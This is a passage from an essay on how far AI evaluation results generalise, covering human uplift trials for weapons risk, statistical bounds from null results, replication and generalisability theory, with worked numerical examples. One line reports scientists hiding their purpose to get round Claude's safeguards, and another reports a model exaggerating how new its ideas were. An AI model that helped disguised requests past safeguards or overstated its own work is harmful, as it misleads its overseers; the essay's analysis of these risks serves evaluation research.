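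Novices may be the wrong proxies for some attackers. The Indian Express article *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* describes scientists who hid the purpose of their research to get around Claude's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't always tell whether the work was for weapons or for legitimate medicine, but any attackers among them had far more training than the volunteers in the Boston laboratory trial.

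Skill with AI also changes over time. One interviewee expected a complete beginner to gain little from a model, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of practice. Ordinary software increasingly includes AI too, so a control group without any AI may soon not reflect how anyone would work without the model being tested.

The model can change during a study too. A cybersecurity researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun to refuse more requests after an update, and that the team could no longer get the earlier version. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, repeatedly gives models the same biology prompts. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless prompts rose from about 37% to 57% in early November.

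An interviewee also complained that people don't distinguish how well users can do a task with AI now from how well they would do it if a developer released the model and they spent the next few years getting better at using AI. A trial measures the first, but a decision about release usually depends on the second. If 5% of novices succeed today, the developer still has to estimate how much practice will help them and what tools other companies will build.

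Another interviewee warned of a "boiling frog" problem, in which the standard of comparison rises so gradually that nobody notices the total change. Suppose each new model adds 4 percentage points to people's success rate, so five releases raise it from 10% to 30%. If researchers compare each model with the previous one in a trial of 110 people, the 95% margin of error on the difference is at least 11 points. They would probably see no clear difference in each trial, even though the success rate tripled over the five releases. They would have a good chance of detecting the rise if they compared the newest model with the starting point.

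The interviewees suggested many remedies. The main ones all have costs or limits:

| Remedy | Cost or limit |
|---|---|
| Train participants to use AI, or select skilled users | They become less like today's users |
| Freeze one version of the model for the whole study | The developer has to cooperate, and the public version may keep changing |
| Supervise the control group and block its access to AI | The setting becomes less like ordinary work |
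| Reward good performance, to imitate real motivation | Control participants have more reason to cheat |
| Compare people who get a new product early with people who get it later | The results come after release has begun |
| Try out the study on AI agents first | Agents may not behave like people |
| Share a library of standard tasks between research groups | The groups have to agree on the tasks and keep them up to date |
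| Show sensitive details only to vetted readers | Everyone else has to trust those readers |

These remedies can make a trial more informative, but none of them produces a sample of attackers or of future users.

### Someone, a certain share, or nobody

What a trial with proxies can support depends on the kind of claim:

- An existence claim is that at least one person can do the task with the system.
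- A frequency claim is that a certain share of a population will do it.
- An exclusion claim is that nobody in a population could.

One valid success is enough to support an existence claim. The person must have completed the task under the stated conditions, without help from staff or a leaked answer. They don't have to be typical, so a convenience sample is fine.

But the person might have succeeded without the system, as some people did in the Boston trial. To show that a model made the difference, researchers need a comparison group or good evidence that the person couldn't have done the task alone.

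A claim about how often something happens in a population requires either a sample of that population or a result that researchers can reweight to match it. A trial with no attackers provides neither for attackers.

A claim that no user would succeed is the hardest kind to support, and it is often what people want from a safety test. Participants' failures can only put a likely upper limit on the success rate among similar people, so they can't prove that everyone would fail.

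### What fifty failures rule out

Suppose 50 people attempt a task with a model and all of them fail. If each had a chance $p$ of success, the chance of 50 failures would be $(1-p)^{50}$. This equals 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 0.058.$$

The upper 95% bound on the success rate is therefore 5.8%. Among 10,000 people like the participants, up to about 580 successes would still be compatible with the result. Larger trials lower the bound slowly:

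| Participants, all of whom fail | Upper 95% bound | Successes still compatible among 10,000 similar people |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2,600 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 580 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The bound doesn't apply to people unlike the participants, however many participants there are. If the 50 participants were all students and the 10,000 users include 100 trained biologists, all 100 biologists might succeed, and the trial would have had the same result whether or not they could.

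The bound also assumes that people make one attempt under the trial's conditions. If the true chance of success is 3% per attempt, 50 people would all fail 22% of the time, but someone who made 20 independent attempts would succeed at least once 46% of the time ($1 - 0.97^{20}$). Real attempts aren't independent, because some people learn from their failures and others keep failing for the same reason. A trial that allows only one attempt can't show which would happen.

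### Other routes to the same goal

Researchers usually study one method of doing harm at a time, because a trial that allowed every method would be unmanageable. A practitioner in Paskov and colleagues' study warned that finding no benefit for one method doesn't rule out a benefit for others. For example, someone who wants to steal a company's data might send an email that tricks an employee into revealing a password, or might exploit a fault in the company's software. A model that doesn't help people write more convincing emails may still help them find software faults.

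Averaging over several routes can also mislead. Suppose a model adds 50 percentage points to the chance of success on one of five routes and nothing on the other four. The average gain is 10 points, but an attacker who discovers the useful route will choose it and gain 50 points.

A null result on one route carries over to other routes if every route includes the same difficult step and the model doesn't help with it. To rely on this, researchers need a theory of what limits attackers, and the theory has to cover routes nobody has thought of yet.

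### What a finite number of tests can certify

Evaluators can run millions of tests on a model, more than any trial with people could. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) works out mathematically which claims such tests can support. In its setup, the evaluator chooses the inputs and sees the scores but can't look inside the model.

Claims about average performance can be fairly easy to certify. Suppose an evaluator wants to estimate a model's average score at each of $m$ law firms, to within a margin $\varepsilon$. If the firms' questions have nothing in common, the number of tests has to grow at least in proportion to the number of firms. If the questions overlap, the evaluator can draw from one shared set and reweight the scores for each firm. The number of tests needed is then, up to a constant,

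$$\frac{(1 + V)\log(m/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the acceptable chance that any estimate is off by more than $\varepsilon$. $V$ measures how much the firms' mixes of questions differ from the best shared mix. For example, if each firm draws evenly from its own half of a common question bank, $V$ is at most 1. With $\delta = 0.05$, going from 100 firms to 10,000 would then require only about 60% more tests.

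This guarantee doesn't depend on how the model works, but the model must stay the same during testing, and the evaluator must know each firm's mix of questions. Nobody knows the mix of requests that future attackers will make, so an evaluator can't use this method to estimate a model's average performance for them.

A claim that a model never fails is much harder to certify. Wu and colleagues consider programs that either pass or fail on each string of $n$ binary digits. If $n$ is 40, there are about 1.1 trillion possible inputs. Suppose a program fails on 100,001 consecutive inputs at an unknown position. An evaluator who runs 2.7 million tests has about a 75% chance of missing all of them, and will then see the same results as from a perfect program.

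In general, an evaluator with $T$ tests can't reliably estimate the number of failures to within $M$ when

$$T(2M + 1) \le 2^{n-2}.$$

"Reliably" here means at least two times in three for every program under consideration. Choosing each test based on earlier results doesn't remove the limit.

The flawed program in this example fails on about one input in 11 million, so its average performance is almost perfect and ordinary users would probably never notice the flaw. But an attacker might search for the failures, and anyone who found one could share it online.

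Wu and colleagues proved this limit for Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations. They expect similar limits for neural networks but haven't proved them. The theorem shows only that passing tests can't rule out hidden blocks of failures when the evaluator knows so little about where failures might be, not that real models have such blocks.

Knowing more about the program can change this. Suppose an evaluator knows that the program checks whether a certain selection of the digits contains an odd number of 1s, but doesn't know whether it uses the right selection. Any wrong selection gives the wrong answer on exactly half of all inputs, so twenty random tests would miss the mistake only about once in a million times. An exclusion claim needs this kind of theory, which links tested cases to untested ones.

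### Four substitutes for a sample

Evaluators who can't sample the people they care about have four main strategies, each of which relies on a theory of what limits performance.

The first approach is to recruit stronger proxies, such as experts in the subject. The theory is that a lack of expertise holds attackers back, so if experts fail with the model, less skilled people will fail too. This is a sensible way to judge overall success, as long as the experts try as hard as an attacker would. It doesn't work for measuring the gain from AI, because experts may already know what the model would tell them. A trial could find no gain among experts even though the model helps novices a lot.

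Giving participants more training should make them more like future users if people today mainly lack practice with AI. Researchers could test this assumption by randomly assigning participants to four or forty hours of training. If the longer training made no difference, lack of practice probably wouldn't be the main obstacle. Training also can't teach participants the methods that future users may rely on but nobody has invented yet.

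In expert elicitation, evaluators use no participants and treat the model's best performance on its own as a guide to what skilled users will eventually achieve. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out on its own, using harmless organisms. Such a test is much easier to repeat on a new model than an eight-week trial, and a participant's poor prompts can't lower the score.

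The theory behind elicitation is that the model, rather than its user, limits performance. If that is wrong, elicitation could overestimate what users can do, because a simulation leaves out manual skills, and a lack of these may have held back the volunteers in Boston. It could also underestimate what users can do, since a person and a model may do better together than the model does alone.

Finally, a developer can leave a safety margin by acting before the results reach the level it considers dangerous. If 5% of participants succeed and the developer's limit is 20%, the success rate could quadruple before reaching the limit. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly users and their tools improve, which the developer has to forecast. Margins also inconvenience harmless users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that the company's wider margin for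 cybersecurity will block some harmless requests.

Elicitation with a safety margin is probably the most practical basis for a release decision, because developers can repeat the tests on every model. Trials with trained participants can check the theory behind this approach. If experts, trained novices and the model alone all fail at the same step, that is fairly good evidence that the step is a real obstacle, though someone may still find a way around it.

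### How Anthropic argues about a threshold

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to its September card, a model has CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model reaches CB-2 if it can functionally replace rare expert talent, which Anthropic considers the limiting factor in developing new weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

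In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version, which Anthropic also judged to be below CB-2. The blogger thezvi quotes the system card's evidence in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Teams that included experts used the model on two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths, with 16 participants in each. Graders have so far given no report written with any model more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also found that the model exaggerated how new its ideas were and cited research that was only superficially relevant.

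The argument has the form of a mechanism test. If the model could replace rare expertise, teams using it should have produced feasible reports. They didn't, so Anthropic concluded that the model can't replace such expertise. A report with a high feasibility score would have counted against that conclusion.

Other results suggest that the model helped a lot. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the reports without the model, compared with 8.4 days for reports made with Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. These results are opinions, and the programmers in METR's first trial were badly wrong about how much AI had helped them.

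The low feasibility scores may not reflect the model's limits, either. The teams had trouble with the software, and Anthropic says the model wasn't necessarily to blame. Better tools might therefore raise the scores. A well-funded weapons programme would also have far longer than 16 hours.

The blogger agrees that Mythos 5.2 hasn't reached CB-2, but asks what score would have changed Anthropic's mind. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed a standard for reporting tests of this kind of risk. It focuses on benchmarks, but its advice applies here too. Developers should state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, what would prove their conclusion wrong, and whether they decided this in advance. For example, if Anthropic had said beforehand that a feasibility score of 6 would count as crossing the threshold, readers could judge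 how close the model came.

Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 5.5 partly by comparing it with an earlier model, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 says the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Such comparisons save time, because exercises with people are hard to repeat for every release. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, notes that Anthropic's evidence depends on such exercises. The newest automated CB-2 test that the reviewers knew of dated from May.

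But comparing each model only with the previous one can hide a large total change. Anthropic's June card, *Claude Fable 5*, already described the CB-2 decision as much less clear than for earlier models. It also said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic has also changed its definition of the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, according to its August *Risk Report* (2026). To show the total change, Anthropic would have to judge the June and November models by the same definition.

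## What replication would justify each kind of generalisation?

Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5.2 can't replace rare expertise rests partly on two exercises with 16 participants each. Outsiders could check this by marking the same reports again, running the same scenarios with 32 new people, or designing a different test of whether the model can do an expert's work. People call all three replication, but they guard against different mistakes.

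### Three ways to repeat a study

Repeating the same study means analysing the same data again or, for a benchmark, using the same model, questions and settings. This catches programming errors, faulty graders and lucky runs. Slough and Tyson (2025), in *Sign-Congruence, External Validity, and Replication*, note that exact replication is typically impossible in social science, because even the sample would have to be identical. Evaluators of AI can come much closer, since anyone who downloads an open model can put the same 200 questions to it a year later. A matching score supports the original evaluation result but neither kind of generalisation, because the repeated test includes no new questions or users.

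Repeating a study with new participants or items, chosen in the same way, shows how much the result depended on the particular sample. A population estimate needs this check, but both samples have to come from the target population. For example, two trials that recruit keen volunteers may agree closely and both overestimate the gain among ordinary staff.

Testing the same claim with a new task or measure is most useful for mechanism tests. If a theory correctly predicts the results of several different experiments, a flaw in one of them can't explain all the successes. This kind of replication is less useful for population estimates, because changing the task or measure usually changes what researchers are estimating.

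A finding can pass one of these checks and fail another. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites large projects that rechecked findings in the social and behavioural sciences:

- When other analysts applied their own methods to the same data, 74% of the reanalyses reached the same qualitative conclusion, but only 34% closely matched the original estimate.
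- When researchers collected new data, about half of the published claims held up with the same pattern, and the new effects were typically less than half as large as the original ones.

The guidelines also report almost no correlation between how well findings hold up when researchers repeat the same analysis, when they try a different one and when they collect new data. None of these figures comes from AI trials, so they are only a rough guide. But a firm that reads about a gain of 10 points in a single trial should be prepared for a repeat trial to show a gain of less than 5.

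### Testing a direction in varied cases

Many theories predict only the direction of an effect. Testing whether that direction holds in new cases, known as sign-generalisation, requires weaker assumptions than using reweighting to carry over the effect's size. Researchers deliberately vary the users, systems, outcomes and contexts (purposive variation) and count the cases in which the predicted direction holds.

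For example, if people in the Oxford medical trial got wrong answers because they left out facts, a checklist of what to mention should help. Researchers could compare people with and without the checklist, then repeat the comparison with one feature changed at a time. The test has five steps:

1. Before collecting data, write down the predicted direction and the list of cases.
2. In each case, estimate the effect and calculate a one-sided p-value. This is the chance of a result at least as favourable to the prediction if the checklist makes no difference.
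3. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
4. With $K$ cases, multiply the smallest p-value by $K$, the next by $K-1$, and so on. If a product is lower than the one before it, raise it to match.
5. Count the products below 0.05. This is the number of cases in which the researchers can claim, at the usual 5% error rate, that the predicted direction holds.

With invented results for five cases:

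| Case | One-sided p-value | Multiply by | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial: online volunteers naming a condition | 0.001 | 5 | 0.005 |
| Another company's model | 0.004 | 4 | 0.016 |
| People over 70 | 0.012 | 3 | 0.036 |
| Choosing the next step instead of naming a condition | 0.030 | 2 | 0.060 |
| Patients in a clinic waiting room | 0.200 | 1 | 0.200 |

The researchers can claim that the checklist helps in at least three of the five cases. Four of the original p-values were below 0.05, but to claim four successes, the researchers must rule out that only three are real. If only three were, each of the other two cases would have a chance of producing a p-value as low as 0.030 by luck, so the researchers double that value to 0.060, which is above 0.05. Statisticians call this a partial conjunction test.

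The waiting-room result doesn't show that checklists are useless to patients, because that trial may simply have been too small.

Extending the finding to an untested case requires the further assumption that the effect there lies between the smallest and largest effects in the tested cases. If all the tested effects are positive, the untested one must be positive too. This argument doesn't work if only three of five tested effects are positive. Researchers can make the assumption more plausible by including some cases where they expect a weaker effect than in their target and some where they expect a stronger one. For example, to draw conclusions about people who are ill at home, they might test both healthy volunteers and exhausted patients in a noisy emergency department.

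In a real example from political science, Martin Bisgaard predicted that whether people credit the governing party for economic news would depend on which party they support. He ran four survey experiments in the United States and Denmark with several measures, which gave 12 estimates for supporters of the governing party and 12 for supporters of the opposition. The partial conjunction test supports his prediction in 11 of the 12 cases for opposition supporters but only 8 of the 12 for governing party supporters. Most of the estimates that didn't support it came from Denmark, where politics is less polarised, so the theory may apply less well there.

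Counting replications can make a theory look stronger than it is, because five groups of similar students would probably give similar results. It can also hide a refutation, because a theory that covers everyone is wrong if the checklist clearly harms one group, however well the theory does for other groups.

### Why two sound studies can disagree

Suppose two research groups test the same model with similar lawyers. One finds that the model raises scores by 8 points, and the other finds that it lowers them by 3. Both could be right if the first group compared the model with no help and the second compared it with a legal database. Lawyers who score 52% unaided, 60% with the model and 63% with the database would produce both results. If the groups overlooked the difference in comparisons, they might spend months looking for differences between the lawyers.

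Slough and Tyson call such a difference an artifactual discrepancy, because it comes from the design of the studies and not from where they took place. A design, in their account, consists of a way of measuring the outcome and a contrast, meaning the two conditions that the study compares. The gap between two results is then

$$e_1 - e_2 = \text{chance} + \text{difference between settings} + \text{difference between designs}.$$

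If both the setting and the design change in a replication, researchers can't tell which one caused a difference in results. METR's trials with software developers have this problem, because other things changed besides the AI tools before the follow-up.

Slough and Tyson call studies harmonised if they use the same measure and the same contrast. They prove that studies that aren't harmonised may find effects in opposite directions even when the effect has the same direction everywhere. Differences in design can also hide the fact that an effect helps people in one place and harms them in another. Running more unharmonised studies reduces the influence of chance, but it never reduces the scope for design differences to produce results in opposite directions, and may increase it.

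The theorem is about what researchers can guarantee, so it doesn't rule out purposive variation, which deliberately changes outcomes and treatments. A small change of wording is unlikely to reverse a large effect, so agreement between varied designs is still good evidence for a theory. Disagreement is much harder to interpret, especially when the effect is close to zero.

For this reason, Slough and Tyson recommend changing one thing at a time. With the legal model, researchers would first run an identical trial in several firms to see whether the setting matters. Within one firm, they would then randomly assign lawyers to the model, the database or neither, to see how much the comparison matters. Finally, they would repeat the three-way trial in other firms to check whether the choice of comparison makes the same difference there. Slough and Tyson admit that harmonising studies may be extremely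 difficult or impossible in some settings. Harmonising should be easier for software than for most social programmes, because researchers can share the tasks, the grading rules and the control group's tools.

### The average site and the next site

For a population estimate, researchers should repeat a harmonised trial at a sample of the places where people will use the result. Suppose five firms do this and the average gain is 10 points. Each trial has a standard error of 4, and the true effects vary between firms with a standard deviation of 8. The standard error of the average is

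$$\sqrt{\frac{4^2 + 8^2}{5}} = 4,$$

which happens to equal the standard error of each trial. The 95% interval for the average effect is $10 \pm 1.96 \times 4$, or about 2 to 18.

A sixth firm wants to know what the model would do for its own staff. Its uncertainty combines the error in the average with the variation between firms:

$$10 \pm 3.18\sqrt{4^2 + 8^2} \approx 10 \pm 28.$$

This prediction interval runs from about −18 to 38. The multiplier is 3.18 instead of 1.96 because five trials give only a rough idea of how much firms differ. (Some statisticians would also use a larger multiplier for the average, which would widen its interval to about −1 to 21.)

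The five trials are therefore fair evidence that the model helps on average across such firms, but not that it will help the next firm. If the average and standard deviation were exactly 10 and 8, and the effects were normally distributed, the model would lower scores at about one firm in ten.

Testing more people at each firm would hardly help. Even if every trial measured its own firm's effect perfectly, the standard error of the average would fall only from 4 to 3.6. Adding 15 more firms would reduce it to 2. But no number of firms would narrow the prediction interval to less than about −6 to 26, because the true effect differs from firm to firm. To predict the sixth firm's effect better, researchers have to find out what makes the effects differ, perhaps staff members' skill with AI, and measure it at that firm.

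Firms that agree to a trial may also be unusual. In *Knowledge Decays*, Munger (2019) cites Allcott's research on a programme with ten replications covering 508,000 households in total. Despite the large samples and useful data on the participants, predictions for other sites were wrong by about ten times the estimated standard error.

Researchers also need to sample dates. Munger describes work by Rosenzweig and Udry on prominent studies that used data from a single year, when unusually high rainfall inflated the effects. Five AI trials in the same month could have a similar problem, because they would all use the same version of the model, and people would have had about the same amount of practice with it. Adding firms that month wouldn't show how much the effect changes over a year.

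### Deciding what to sample more

An AI system's score also varies with the items, the harness, the raters and the occasion of the test. Researchers can use generalisability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, to estimate how much each source contributes to this variation and decide which to sample more.

Researchers start with a pilot study in which, ideally, every model attempts every item with every harness on several occasions, and every rater marks every answer. They then split the variance of the scores into components. Some components don't matter for comparing models. If a harness lowers every model's score by 5 points, the ranking stays the same. The trouble comes from interactions, as when a harness suits some models better than others. Ignoring more complicated interactions, the error variance in a comparison of models is

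$$\sigma^2_{\text{error}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{mi}}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma^2_{mh}}{n_h} + \frac{\sigma^2_{mr}}{n_r} + \frac{\sigma^2_{mo}}{n_o}.$$

Here $\sigma^2_{mi}$ measures how much models differ in which items they find hard, and $n_i$ is the number of items. The other terms do the same for harnesses, raters and occasions. If $\sigma^2_m$ is the variance of the models' lasting differences, the generalisability coefficient is

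$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}.$$

A coefficient of 1 means that the observed differences between models would persist with new items, harnesses, raters and occasions, and 0 means that they are all error.

Suppose $\sigma^2_m = 36$, $\sigma^2_{mi} = 1{,}600$ and $\sigma^2_{mh} = 25$, in squared percentage points, and that raters and occasions make no difference:

| Design | Error from items | Error from harnesses | $G$ |
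|---|---|---|---|
| 200 items, one harness | 8 | 25 | 0.52 |
| 1,200 items, one harness | 1.3 | 25 | 0.58 |
| Unlimited items, one harness | 0 | 25 | 0.59 |
| 200 items, two harnesses | 8 | 12.5 | 0.64 |

Adding a second harness improves the comparison more than adding a thousand items would, and it requires only 200 extra runs per model. With one harness, the coefficient can't rise above 0.59, however many items are used. The evaluator wouldn't notice this limit, because results from a single harness don't show how much the choice of harness affects scores. More items would shrink the reported margin of error without reducing the largest source of error.

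*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes the same argument about language models that grade other models. If a judge favours certain systems, only adding more judges, not more items, will reduce the resulting error.

The arithmetic also applies to claims about language models in general. Suppose a researcher finds that extra steps make one company's models fail more often. Asking those models another thousand questions would make the estimate for them more precise, but would provide no evidence about other companies' models. Adding five versions from the same family wouldn't help much, because related models probably share training data and weaknesses. The researcher needs to test models from different families, as Jo and Wilson did when they tested paraphrases on Llama, Qwen and Gemma.

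*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied generalisability theory to the safety of five models, with four scaffolds and four benchmarks. The generalisability coefficient was only 0.25, mainly because different models did well on different benchmarks. The paper projects that eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks would raise it to 0.51. But five models are too few to estimate how much models differ in general, so the 95% interval around 0.25 runs from 0 to 0.88, and the projection is also very uncertain.

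Other applications treat different things as error. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) audits the brands that language models recommend. In its coefficient, differences between prompts are what researchers want to measure, and disagreement between models is error. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats three prompt styles as a sample of the many that people use, and concludes that style contributed little variance compared with other sources. Coefficients from these studies therefore can't be compared directly with coefficients from a ranking of models.

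All of these calculations treat the harnesses or prompts as random draws from a larger set, although nobody has a list to draw them from. Slough and Tyson object to treating differences in research design as random error, and developers don't choose harnesses at random. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) uses the theory to divide a computing budget between items, prompt wordings and repeated runs. It recommends using the results as a diagnosis instead of a mechanical rule, because they depend on which prompts and judges were in the pilot. That seems right, since a pilot with three harnesses can show that the choice of harness matters, but not how much it would matter across every harness in use. A company that will only use one harness doesn't need to sample others, and should spend its budget on items that resemble its work.

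### When the model changes before the repeat

By the time the Boston laboratory trial ended, even an immediate repeat would have tested old technology. Munger sees this as a general difficulty for social science, because all evidence comes from the past and people apply it in the future. He calls external validity "temporal validity" when the target is a later date. He argues that knowledge decays when conditions appear that no earlier study could have included. For example, research from before smartphones can't show how they change the effect of censorship on protest. Reweighting the old data doesn't help, because nobody in it had a smartphone.

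Online platforms change especially fast. Munger's *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* discusses experiments on Facebook and Instagram that researchers ran in 2020 and published in 2023. In one, some users saw posts in chronological order instead of an algorithm's selection. Instagram moved to a much more algorithmic feed in 2021, so researchers can no longer repeat the experiment on the same product.

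If only the mix of users changes, researchers can track the mix and reweight earlier results, as long as no new kind of user appears. If the effect on each kind of user changes, they have to repeat the trial. When both are changing, as they usually are with AI, Munger recommends frequent studies with a regularly updated panel of participants.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends pinning the model version for the whole study. Others can then repeat the trial for as long as the developer keeps that version available. This helps in mechanism tests, where an unnoticed update could be mistaken for an effect of the experiment. But a population estimate can still go out of date, because two years later nobody may be using the pinned version, even if the estimate is still accurate for it.

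Researchers can still use the old version as a comparison in later trials. Suppose the old version raises scores by 10 points in January. In July, researchers randomly assign similar people to the old version, the new version or no model, and find gains of 13 points with the old version and 16 with the new one. About 3 points of the increase since January come from changes in the users or their circumstances, and about 3 come from the new version. Without the old version in the July trial, researchers might have attributed all 6 points to the new version. Each group would have to be large, though, because chance could easily produce differences of 3 points in a small trial.

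Munger considers theory the best guide to truly new conditions. He also wants political scientists to give more credit to purely descriptive research, which is often cheap to keep up to date. For AI, usage records and automated benchmarks could show when conditions have changed enough to require another trial.

*Gnostic notes on temporal validity*, a reply to Munger's later article on the subject, suggests that his conclusions may be too pessimistic about research in practice. In its summary, his argument applies to analysts who are unwilling to make strong assumptions. Few decisions require an analyst to be so cautious. For example, a firm choosing software for the next year only needs to assume that its staff and their work won't change much, and it can check that assumption during the year.

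Claims about mechanisms may also hold for longer than estimates. People may continue to leave out important facts whichever chatbot they use, even if the resulting loss of accuracy changes with every release. But a chatbot that reliably asks for the missing facts would remove the problem, so researchers would have to retest the mechanism on new systems.

### How much one trial can claim

A single trial can support a claim if the claim is narrow enough. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* provides a template that names the population and task, the kind of access to AI, the estimated change with its confidence interval, the outcome, the comparison and the study period. It ends with a reminder that any wider claim needs more evidence. METR's first trial would fit the template like this:

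Among 16 experienced developers working on their own open-source projects in early 2025, allowing AI increased the time per task by 19% (95% interval 2% to 39%) compared with banning it. Applying this estimate to other developers, projects or tools requires more evidence.

The claim "AI slows programmers down" doesn't fit the template because it leaves out nearly everything a reader needs to judge whether the result applies elsewhere.

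The guidelines also recommend a threshold of $p < 0.005$ for new causal claims about AI, instead of the usual 0.05, because early studies set precedents for a young field and researchers have many choices in how they analyse the data. They allow a looser threshold for direct replications and for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people in each group. They advise researchers to report exact p-values and describe the evidence as "suggestive", "strong" or "very strong", instead of sorting results into significant and non-significant.

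The stricter threshold requires bigger trials. A trial needs about 98 people per group at a threshold of 0.05, and 166 at 0.005, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. The human uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues asked about had a median of 110 participants in total. The guidelines estimate that checking whether an effect differs between subgroups takes about four times the sample needed for the main effect.

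A stricter significance threshold reduces false alarms, but estimates from the small trials that pass it are more exaggerated. If the true gain is 5 points and the standard error is 4, a positive estimate has to exceed about 11 points, more than twice the true gain, to reach $p < 0.005$. To reach $p < 0.05$, it has to exceed only about 8. Researchers should therefore publish the results that miss the threshold too, and repeat the trials that pass.

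The $p < 0.005$ threshold best suits new claims that a mechanism exists or that a product helps people. It matters less for a population estimate, because a buyer needs to know the size of the effect and its margin of error. It would be a poor rule for warnings about danger, since a developer that waited for a result to meet it before adding safeguards could easily miss a serious risk in a small trial. The guidelines are new, and nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research.

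Whatever threshold researchers use, they should decide before a replication which result would count against their claim:

| Claim | Variation needed | Result that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| This model scored 80% on this benchmark | None: the same version, items, harness and grader | A rerun gives a score outside the range expected from chance |
| It would score about 80% on similar questions | New questions from the same source | The interval for the new score excludes 80% |
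| Model A is better than model B at this kind of task | Several harnesses, sets of items and raters | B wins clearly with some reasonable harnesses or raters |
| Extra steps cause language models to fail | Matched problems that differ only in the number of steps, with several model families | A well-elicited model that the theory covers does just as well on the longer problems |
| A checklist helps people get better answers from chatbots | Different users, systems, outcomes and contexts, one change at a time | A precise estimate of no benefit, or of harm, in a case that the theory covers |
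| The model raises scores by about 10 points on average across firms | The same trial at a random sample of firms, on several dates | A new sample of firms gives an interval that excludes 10 |
| The model will help the next firm | Enough firms to measure how much the effect varies, and data on why it varies | The prediction interval for that firm includes zero or harm |
| The gain will last through the next release | Repeated trials that include both the old version and the new one | The gain with the new version is clearly smaller than with the old one |

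## Do separate studies add up to a claim about deployment?

A law firm deciding whether to let its staff use an AI assistant rarely has one study that answers the question. It usually has to combine several pieces of evidence into an argument like this:

1. A model gets a high score on a legal benchmark.
2. The score shows that the model can reason about law.
3. A research product built on the model will therefore write good memos.
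4. Lawyers will check the memos and correct most of the remaining mistakes.
5. Few mistakes will reach clients, so the firm should use the product.

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that such a chain can fail even if there is good evidence for every step. If $C_1$ is the inference from one step to the next and $C_2$ is the inference that follows it, then

$$\text{Warr}(C_1) \wedge \text{Warr}(C_2) \not\Rightarrow \text{Warr}(C_2 \circ C_1).$$

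Even if each inference is well supported, the chain of inferences may not be. The steps concern different things: a model's answers, a product's drafts, the memos after review, and the effects on clients. People easily overlook these differences because they call all of it "legal work".

### One score, several predictions

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the underlying problem in 1955. He defined "grue" to mean green if first examined before a certain future date, and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but these claims predict different colours for the first emerald examined after that date.

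Benchmarks raise a more realistic version of the problem, because a good score can have several explanations. If the questions come with the relevant statutes and cases, a model that does well may be good at legal reasoning in general, or only at answering questions once someone else has found the law. These explanations predict different results when a lawyer asks the model to find the current law, so evaluators need to include questions like that to distinguish between them.

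Goodman's solution was to trust descriptions that people have often used successfully in past predictions. That gives limited support to "legal reasoning", because its long record comes from people and not from language models. Reynolds asks evaluators to state exactly which new cases they are extending a result to and what could make the extension fail, but he doesn't propose a general solution.

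### Where one study ends and the next begins

His audit compares the end point of one study with the starting point of the next. An evaluator describes both in five respects. In one of Reynolds's invented examples, a model answers 90% of benchmark questions correctly, and a separate study finds that lawyers catch 99% of the made-up citations in a product's drafts:

| | Benchmark study | Review study |
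|---|---|---|
| Object | A model | A product that searches for cases |
| Population | Questions with legal materials supplied | Routine research requests |
| Conditions | The benchmark's rules | A written review procedure |
| Outcome | Correct answers | Made-up citations that lawyers catch |
| Period | The date of the test | The dates of the review study |

Every row differs, and each difference needs either further evidence or a good reason to think it harmless. Suppose that in 20% of requests the product overlooks a case that courts must follow, and nobody has told the lawyers to search for missing cases. Then one in five final memos will have a serious defect, even though both original results are true.

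A chain can also fail when all five descriptions match. Suppose two products each write 100 memos on the same requests, and the same lawyers review them all. These figures are invented:

| | Defective drafts | Defects caught | Defects left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product with the higher benchmark score | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Product with the lower score | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| Both | 50 | 45 | 5 |

The lawyers catch 90% of defects overall. If the firm applies that rate to the higher-scoring product, it will expect one defect to remain per 100 memos, but four will. It will also choose the wrong product. This could happen if the higher-scoring product mostly leaves out cases, which is hard to notice, while the lower-scoring one mostly invents them.

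Let $B$ be the benchmark score, $D$ the state of the draft and $Z$ the state of the final memo. The firm needs

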